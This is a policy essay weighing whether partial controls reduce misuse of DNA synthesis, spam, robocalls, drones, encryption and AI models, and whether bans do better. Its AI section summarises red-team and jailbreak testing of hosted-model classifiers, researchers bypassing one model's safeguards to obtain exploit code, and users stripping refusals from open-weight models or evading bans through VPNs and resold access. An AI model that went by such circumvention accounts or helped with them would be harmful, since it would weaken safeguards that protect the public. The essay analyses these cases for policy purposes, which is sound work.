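A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, and nobody has observed either.

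### What partial coverage could be worth

How much screening helps depends on what a refused buyer does next. In this invented example, ten groups try to buy DNA for a weapon over a number of years, and each would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody screened. Companies that screen catch 90% of bad orders, and the groups cannot tell which companies screen. The table uses the formula for rare events to give the chance that at least one group causes a catastrophe.

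| Companies that screen | Refused groups give up or get caught | Refused groups can try twice more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 80% | 5% | 12% |
| All | 2% | 5% |

If groups can keep trying after a refusal, screening by a fifth of companies achieves almost nothing. Screening by half of companies, with one refusal stopping a group for good, works better than screening by 80% when groups can keep trying. Reporting refused orders to the police may therefore help as much as recruiting more companies to screen, which supports the reporting duty in the November policy.

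If half of the groups that a refusal would have stopped find another route that works equally well, the risk with 80% of companies screening rises from 5% to 12%. The risk is also higher if the refused groups are mostly the incompetent ones, as in the earlier example with twenty people. Still, a fall from 18% to 12% would matter a great deal when the event is a pandemic.

IFP's writers worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande on a more detailed model. It follows a malicious buyer who may give up before ordering, may find a company that doesn't screen, and may try again after a refusal unless the police intervene. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but the benefit grew quickly once more than 50–60% screened. IFP describes its 80% target as ambitious but not a special threshold. The probabilities in this model are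 also assumptions, so it supports a conclusion about how the benefit changes as more companies screen, but not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

IFP cites LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars, as evidence that partial coverage can deter. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison makes DNA screening look more effective than it is. A car thief steals repeatedly, so even a small chance of picking a car with a transmitter adds up, while a weapon-maker might need very few orders. The transmitter also led police to the thief, but police can't trace a buyer through a refused order that nobody reports. In IFP's own model, screening brings little benefit even at coverage far above 2%.

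### No attacks to count

Researchers could roughly judge the spam and robocall rules because there were millions of messages and calls to count. For DNA screening, there have been no known attacks either before or after the rules. That record would be the same whether screening deterred people, nobody tried, or the biology was too difficult for those who did. Refused orders don't settle whether screening works either, since most refused customers may be legitimate researchers with poor paperwork.

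As a proxy, testers can still measure the share of forbidden requests that companies catch. IFP's goal is for 90% of companies to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Once NIST starts testing companies and their software, it may produce such a figure, though publishing the details would help people trying to evade screening.

The inevitability argument therefore cannot be judged for DNA screening, which has also not had a proper trial because it was voluntary for most of its history and the first American rule with verification and penalties is a month old. The available evidence gives the argument only limited support. Some companies did not screen when it was voluntary, and patchy screening probably does little to stop a persistent buyer, but that is a reason to expect wider coverage to work better. The burden on lawful buyers also looks small enough that screening would be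 worthwhile even if it stopped only a minority of attempts.

No country appears to have banned DNA synthesis, and a ban would halt much medical research while leaving the other routes open. The closest American law, a 2004 statute, bans a misuse of the technology rather than the technology itself. It makes it a crime to make the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. Even so, its definition covered any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's genetic sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 the government's advisory board recommended repealing the law.

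## How often did the argument hold, and do bans do better?

The five cases have seven verdicts because encryption and drones each needed two. The table gives separate verdicts for controls on encryption itself and for police action against criminals who used it.

| Control | Measured change | Likely cause | Displacement | Cost to lawful users | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption: key escrow and export limits | No measure of crime; strong encryption reached most people years later | Export limits on large software firms | Some buyers chose foreign or free products | Weak protection for millions of people | Cannot be judged |
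| Abuse of encryption: police access to criminal phone networks | 6,558 arrests and over 200 threats to life averted after EncroChat; no lasting fall in trafficking | Police reading the messages | Customers moved to the next network | Police searched everyone on a network; other encryption unaffected | Held in part |
| Spam: consent and opt-out laws, card-network complaints, filters | No detectable effect of the American law; spam sent from Canada down 37%; most counterfeit software sellers gone | Complaints closed the software trade; the laws' effect is unclear | Drug sellers changed banks; some Canadian firms turned to telemarketing | Some lawful marketing stopped | Held in part |
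| Robocalls: consent rules, signed caller IDs, action through carriers | Calls to one honeypot down 25–50% by 2024; unwanted calls up in 2025; car-warranty calls down at least 80% | Carriers, for the warranty calls; otherwise unclear | Other unwanted calls took up the slack, or would have risen anyway | Compliance costs and some wrongly graded calls | Held in part |
| Drones near airports: registration, no-fly software, Remote ID | Reports roughly flat since 2016, while the fleet probably grew | Unknown | Not measured | Small | Cannot be judged |
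| Drones at English and Welsh prisons: no-fly zones, heavy sentences | Incidents up 43% in the year to March 2025 | High profits and little risk of capture | Smugglers had no need to move | Small | Held |
| DNA orders: mostly voluntary screening | No known attacks before or after | Unknown | Refused buyers can try other companies | Up to 20% on the price of a gene if a person checks every order | Cannot be judged |

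The inevitability argument held in one case, held in part in three and never failed outright. The evidence on three more cases is too thin to judge. That is a better record than critics of the argument might expect. But in the cases where it held only in part, partial controls did reduce abuse, if only for a while or on some routes.

The result also depends on counting technologies instead of individual measures. Carriers nearly ended the car-warranty calls, and complaints to card networks closed most of the trade in counterfeit software, while phone calls and card payments stayed lawful. The inevitability argument still wasn't rated "failed" for either technology as a whole, because other scam calls and other spam continued. Counting by technology is the right way to judge whether the overall problem shrank, but it hides measures worth copying.

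### What the successes had in common

The most effective measures worked through a few firms that abusers needed. Three banks handled most of the payments for spam-advertised goods, and each criminal phone network ran on one company's servers. A drone pilot doesn't need such a firm once he owns the drone. Working through a dominant supplier doesn't guarantee success either, since DJI sold most of the commercial drones in the United States, yet sightings did not stay higher after it removed its no-fly software.

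Abuse is also easier to curb when it depends on scale or on payments that somebody can interrupt. Filters can make spam unprofitable because spammers need volume, while a smuggler needs only one successful flight. Smugglers need to be paid too, but their money doesn't have to pass through a bank that must follow Visa's rules.

It also helps if investigators can see the abuse and trace it to a person or company. Tracebacks did this for the car-warranty calls. Prison officers find the packages that drones drop but rarely find the pilots.

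The last feature is harm spread over many small acts. It has more effect on how useful an imperfect control is than on how well the control works. A missed case matters far less in spam filtering than in DNA screening.

Five cases cannot prove this pattern. Spam and robocalls are similar and have all four features, so nobody can tell from them which feature mattered. The features were also chosen after looking at the results, so the pattern may fit only by chance. And success is easiest to measure where abuse consists of millions of visible acts that cross a few firms' systems. Controls on rarer or better-hidden abuse may work just as well without anyone being able to show it.

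### Do bans only postpone?

The inevitability argument supports a ban only if bans do better than these mixed results. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past 1,000 years and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships for exploration, but most lasted little longer than it normally took for a technology to become obsolete, and recent ones were shorter still. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he concluded that prohibitions are "in effect postponements", because a technology banned in one place thrives in another.

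Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that have ended, which could by itself produce the trend toward shorter bans. For example, if half of all bans in every century lasted 10 years and half lasted 200, a chart drawn in 2000 would show both lengths for bans that began in 1700. For bans that began in 1950, it would show only the 10-year ones, because the others would still be in force.

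Kelly also concedes that it is much harder to say whether bans work while they last. That question matters more for curbing abuse, because a ban that ends after 50 years may have prevented 50 years of harm.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases that point the opposite way. It describes technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which were meant to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas warns that it is often hard to tell why a government stopped, since some projects ended because of cost or infighting.

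The research group AI Impacts runs a similar search. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet artificially. No law forbids it outright, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
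- Nuclear power. Italy banned it, while American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Vaccine challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose. Ethics boards rarely approve them.

Only the Italian measure was plainly a ban. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when backed by enforceable rules. It adds that the temptation to pursue the technologies may have been weaker than it looks, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than the developers. AI Impacts also estimates that resisting nuclear power costs the countries involved $1 billion to $10 billion a year and leads to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths.

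AI Impacts lists only cases where restraint worked, and Kelly's chart leaves out bans that lasted, so neither can show how often bans succeed.

People who want a ban sometimes rely on evidence for milder restrictions. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for a ban on advanced AI research, answers pessimists by pointing out how much governments already restrict. Its examples include oversight of uranium enrichment, approval of new drugs and licensing exams for hairdressers. These show that governments can slow a technology down, but all three are partial controls rather than bans.

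Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three AI Impacts cases, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because copying is easier than inventing and the benefits are obvious once the invention exists. Encryption, email, automatic dialling, drones and DNA synthesis were all on sale before the disputes over them. If Heninger is right, bans on them would probably do worse than the examples of restraint on these lists.

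### Russia's bans on messaging apps

Russia's ban on Telegram, a messaging app, is a closer comparison with the encryption case. The authorities began blocking it on 13 April 2018, after the company refused to give its encryption keys to the Federal Security Service, according to Meduza's *Russia unblocks Telegram* (2020). The ban covered only that app, not encryption in general.

Roskomnadzor, Russia's state censor, blocked millions of internet addresses to try to cut off Telegram. Ridl, a website about Russian politics, reported that the blocking caused only sporadic outages in the app but considerable damage to other services. Telegram's Russian audience doubled during the ban, from around 15 million to 30 million. Its worldwide user count also doubled over roughly the same period, from 200 million to 400 million, so the Russian growth doesn't show that the ban backfired. The ban made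 little visible difference either way, and the authorities lifted it on 18 June 2020.

Russia's second attempt had a larger effect. By June 2026, after new restrictions on foreign messaging apps and mobile internet, WhatsApp's Russian audience had fallen by 43% and Telegram's by 49% (Antipov, *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, 2026). Officials were also pushing people towards state-backed alternatives. The fall may not last, because in October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, and Telegram's was growing too (CNews, *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх*, 2026).

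Ordinary users bore much of the burden. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a virtual private network (VPN), which hides her location, to chat with friends abroad on WhatsApp. She has to turn it off to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website rejects VPN connections, and she keeps a second phone for messages from clients.

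These figures measure how many people use the apps, not whether terrorists or criminals, the official reason for the first ban, found it harder to communicate. Halving an audience is a large effect, but the people most determined to keep an app are the most likely to learn to get around a block. Bambauer's point about internet censorship also applies here. If the aim is to move most people to services the state can watch, the second ban may have succeeded.

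### The ban on CFCs

The strongest evidence for bans comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The 1987 agreement only required rich countries to halve their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1990, governments began turning this limit into a phase-out, and CFC production for these uses was supposed to end worldwide by the start of 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

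Some manufacturers broke the ban, and the way scientists caught them helps explain why it held. Two networks measure the air at 13 remote sites. From the yearly change in a gas's concentration, and from how long the gas survives in the atmosphere, scientists can calculate how much the world must be emitting. One such gas, CFC-11, should have been disappearing faster after 2010 as factories stopped making it. By 2013 its decline had slowed instead. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the networks, gives these estimates of emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

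| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Scientists announced the apparent violation in 2018. Two stations in eastern Asia had detected plumes of polluted air, and researchers used wind records to trace them to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Countries stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions were back at about their earlier level. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls the 2018 case the first known substantive violation of the treaty. It quotes Stephen Montzka, the scientist who led the global study, saying the protocol "appears to have passed".

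Even this ban did not end emissions. The illegally produced CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which will keep leaking it for years. About 40% of the drop in emissions, with a wide margin of error, occurred outside eastern China, and scientists have not been able to find out where because of gaps in monitoring. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaks from those factories. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

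The long-term trend is still good. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that China had succeeded in phasing out CFC-12, a related gas. Bad weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the harmful chemicals as it did in 2000, according to NOAA (2026).

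The ban on CFCs had most of the advantages that helped partial controls elsewhere. The gases came from a small number of factories that were hard to move, and anybody with the right instruments could detect cheating from another country. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Controls on smuggled drones or copied software have none of these advantages. Unlike drones and software, CFCs did their damage in ordinary use, so there was little harmless use to protect.

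### Bans on weapons and on single abuses

Some bans on weapons have no comparable way to detect cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, as Heninger notes. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes it as the first ban in more than 100 years on a specific weapon before its wide deployment. But the protocol has no system for verifying compliance and does not prevent countries from developing or stockpiling the lasers, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). No army has made such lasers a standard weapon, but given these gaps it is hard to say how much of that is due to the ban and how much to armies preferring other weapons.

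Outlawing a single abuse also leaves some of it in place. The United States has prohibited recorded sales calls without written consent since 2009, yet Americans still receive billions of unwanted robocalls. This is not direct evidence about a ban on automatic dialling, but it is a reason not to assume that people will obey a ban.

Bans don't reliably do better. They can work very well where production is concentrated and cheating is visible, but partial controls also tend to work in those conditions. The inevitability argument justifies a ban only where partial controls fail and a ban succeeds. CFCs are the best candidate, though governments moved to a ban before finding out what a 50% cut would have achieved. Among the five technologies, the argument clearly held for only one abuse, drone deliveries to prisons, and a ban on drones would have to stop the same smugglers.

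### Which cases are missing?

All five technologies survived and stayed lawful, which may make partial controls look better than they are. Where milder rules failed badly, governments may have banned the technology, which would exclude it from a comparison like this one. Leaded petrol and asbestos, which many countries now ban, could be examples.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because controls that work well stop being news, while people still argue about spam and encryption because those problems persist. The Swedish identity checks on cheques would probably count as a failure of the inevitability argument, and human gene editing might count as another. Heninger knows of only one researcher who altered human embryos that became children, and China arrested him, while laboratories everywhere use gene editing lawfully. Nuclear technology is harder to score. About ten countries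 have the bomb, far fewer than could have built it, but one use could outweigh decades of restraint.

Booters and sexual deepfakes, on the other hand, would be additions that help the argument.

Even without these biases, four judged cases are too few to rule out a much better record for partial controls, or a worse one. If partial controls succeeded outright for 40% of all technologies, four cases picked at random would still include no such success about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

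The most useful additions would be technologies that one country banned and a similar country only regulated. AI Impacts lists fracking and genetically modified crops among the cases it has not yet investigated, and some countries have resisted each while others went ahead. The disputes over both are mostly about the effects of ordinary use, so they would be a better test of bans than of efforts to curb abuse.

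## Do controls on access to AI models reduce misuse?

Phone carriers and card networks could curb abuse because abusers had to go through them. An AI company is in a similar position while it runs its model on its own servers. People who use a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, send each request to the developer, which can read it, refuse it or block the sender. But a developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers, set in training, that make it work. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machine and change it, and nobody can recall the copies.

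### What developers give up when they publish

Developers of hosted models usually combine several controls. They train the model to decline dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can stop the model from answering. They can verify customers' identities before allowing riskier uses. They can search stored conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, then close the accounts involved. They can also release a model to a few trusted organisations first, or withdraw it.

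Publishing a model's weights permanently removes most of these controls, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of training | Possible | Possible |
| Train the model to refuse | Possible, and the developer can keep improving it | Possible, but users can often undo it |
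| Filter requests and replies | Possible | Only on servers whose owners choose to do it |
| Check users and close accounts | Possible | Only on servers whose owners choose to do it |
| Release in stages | Possible | Only until publication |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible |

Refusals alone have done little to restrain open models. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model's occasional refusals barely slowed the testers. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

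Lawful users gain a lot from open weights, though. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

### Mythos for a few companies

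On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, but did not put it on general sale. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might be used for cyberattacks if its release were not limited.

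Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, collected the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. On an index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (margin of error 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about 3 months ahead.

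Mythos was less clearly an advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded about 2.4 times the 2025 level of serious vulnerabilities in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use to Glasswing, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw. The startup AISLE said even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

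These figures measure what the model could do and what defenders did with it, but they don't count attacks, so they can't show how much misuse the restriction prevented. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. That is also weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 was probably worse at writing exploits, and UK AISI and CAISI note that the public versions of the American hosted models they tested have safeguards switched on. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the model was harmless or that the safeguards worked.

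The best-supported benefit is that companies repaired flaws through Glasswing before most attackers had a tool as good as Mythos. Epoch AI thought that if everyone had such abilities, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The restriction postponed that problem.

### The filters on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

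In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short session. Another outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

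These results are better than anything comparable for open models, but they are a proxy for misuse, like the share of dangerous orders that DNA companies catch. Someone the classifiers block may give up, settle for Opus 4.8's answer or go to another company, and Anthropic's tests don't measure which of these happens.

The filters also interrupt lawful users. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nearly all sessions are innocent. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were malicious (an invented figure), a filter that triggered in 5% of a million sessions would stop 50,000, of which at most 100 would be malicious. At least 499 in every 500 interrupted sessions would be innocent.

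Most users whose requests go to a weaker model are only mildly harmed, since that model is still capable. Biologists and security specialists are affected more. When Fable launched, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and its help page for newer versions says users who do routine security work should expect this to happen often. Businesses also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

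### Nineteen days without either model

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

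The order came closer to a ban than any other measure against an AI model discussed here, though it covered only two products from one company. It took effect at once because no copies of Fable existed outside the servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. In the 1990s, by contrast, encryption export limits restricted software companies while free programs like PGP spread abroad. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the government could not have shut off access to the model.

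The order may have prevented little misuse. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several could find the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down Amazon's finding. But if Anthropic was right, attackers could get the same capabilities elsewhere, while the order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were meant to have a head start.

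The episode led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. A government that could demand a better filter without a shutdown would have got the same result with far less disruption to everyone else.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that governments know when one is worth acting on. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do. Amazon's technique would score low on that criterion. The same reasoning applies to filters on hosted models in general, which can only prevent misuse that freely available models can't already assist.

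Guillermopower took the Chinese lab Zhipu AI's June result as proof that this margin had vanished, but that result concerned finding bugs, the skill in which Epoch AI saw the smallest difference between Mythos and earlier models. Hosted models still had a large margin in June, at least for carrying out attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released that month, reached step 11 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

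### Accounts that OpenAI closed

Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports on the accounts it bans. In October 2026, its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described how the company had closed two groups of accounts behind covert propaganda, one Russian and one Iranian.

Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. People there did research for it without knowing who was behind it, and much of what it published appeared to be their own work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write up their achievements for their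 superiors.

The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI detected this misuse but didn't prevent much of it. The campaigns had already run, and the Russian one depended mainly on its staff and its false front, which banning ChatGPT accounts doesn't remove. OpenAI's block on access from Russia had also failed, because the operators used VPNs to get round it, as described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

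Detection was still useful. The operators drafted their progress reports in ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them, much as EncroChat's customers had used phones that the police could read. This helped OpenAI link Russia to campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to it, and OpenAI passed information to the authorities. If the operators had used an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no reports to find.

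Users who lose their accounts often come back. In October 2024 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation it called Stop News. A year later it banned more accounts linked to the operation, which was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people running such schemes may use different models at different stages, so a ban by one company can leave the rest of the scheme running.

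The clearest example of prevention is a case described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The refusal kept ChatGPT from contributing to the plan, but it doesn't establish that the campaign never happened, since a smear can be planned without AI.

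### Leaving hacking out of the lessons

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Filtering training data is the main control that remains in place after a model's weights are published. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that Moonshot trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a possible 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the small drop in successes is probably the better guide, because an attacker with many possible targets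 can usually move on to a flaw that the model can exploit.

The effect was probably modest because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, so the cuts did little to hinder lawful programmers.

Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro also had less effect because an attacker can use a competitor's model instead. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5% without the cuts, so the cuts lowered the best score available from the two models by less than five points. Every publisher of capable open models would have to make similar cuts for the full effect, and a user with enough skill and computing power could still train the missing material back in.

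Independent testing suggests the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes attacks on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners in June. It was the first open-weight model to do so, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

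### How many months does a restriction buy?

Open models will probably match any given hosted model eventually, so restrictions on hosted models mostly delay misuse. The delay lasts until the restriction ends or somebody publishes equally capable weights, whichever comes first. Even a perfect 19-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos 5 could not have delayed misuse by more than 19 days.

The second period is the lag of open models behind hosted ones. Researchers measure it by finding an older hosted model with the same score as the open model and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a similar lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's hacking index.

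Measures of general ability show a shorter lag. In September Mozilla put it at about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The hacking figures are more relevant here, because defenders need to know when attackers will get that ability, and a model may catch up faster in conversation than in breaking into networks.

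The Mythos models allow a rough check. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, and Moonshot's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days later. That is just under five months. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April and was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5, so for its level of ability the restriction bought up to seven months. (Three test networks can't settle whether K3.1 Pro matches the Mythos models at everything, so the real lag may be longer.)

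A seven-month lead is useful because it renews with each new model. If Anthropic and its competitors restrict the dangerous abilities of each one, defenders will always have tools a few months better than those attackers can run freely. The lead shrinks if open models catch up faster. One company also can't secure it alone, because a rival that sold an equally capable model without filters would make the restrictions useless on the day of the launch.

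Developers can also try to preserve the lag. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation because it could give competitors abilities close to Fable's, which they might then release without safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this lengthens the lag.

The time helps only if defenders use it. Finding a flaw in April doesn't protect customers until the software's maker has written a repair and they have installed it. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities shows that flaws were found quickly in the spring, but not how many hospitals and small firms had installed the repairs by November.

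### The attacks since September

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but of the same kinds. The NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

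The attacks increased even though hosted models had more safeguards in 2026 than ever before. This is weak evidence for the inevitability argument because there is no baseline. The models had improved and more people had learned to use them, so there might have been many more attacks without any controls.

It is also unclear whether attackers chose open models to avoid filters or to save money. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price alone would have given attackers a good reason to choose DeepSeek.

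The trade in resold access is better evidence about the controls, because people don't normally pay a middleman for something they can easily buy themselves. Some buyers may have wanted a discount, but others were probably people whom the developer would have turned away or soon banned. This suggests that the checks are an obstacle, though one that buyers can pay to get around. A resold account still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer has a chance of noticing that many people are using it, which nobody has with a downloaded model.

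### Should defenders or developers do more?

The NCSC's judgement supports the case for resilience, which means preparing the targets of misuse instead of controlling the tool. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore want institutions to reform.

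In computer security, resilience depends largely on installing updates promptly, limiting what each account can reach and keeping backups. These measures still work if an attacker switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, and they also help against attackers who use no AI. They don't require an agreement with China, where the leading open-weight labs are, and they don't inconvenience biologists or cassava farmers.

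However, many organisations still don't follow the old advice to update software and keep backups. The claim that good practice would stop nearly every attack is similar to the mistaken assumption that people could be different. A fair comparison would be between imperfect AI filters and the security that hospitals, councils and small firms actually have.

The NCSC was also judging attacks since September, most of which came before anyone could download K3.1 Pro. If Epoch AI is right that abilities like Mythos's require much faster repairs, ordinary good practice may protect people less well in 2027. It is too soon to tell, because the weights had been public for less than three weeks when the NCSC reported.

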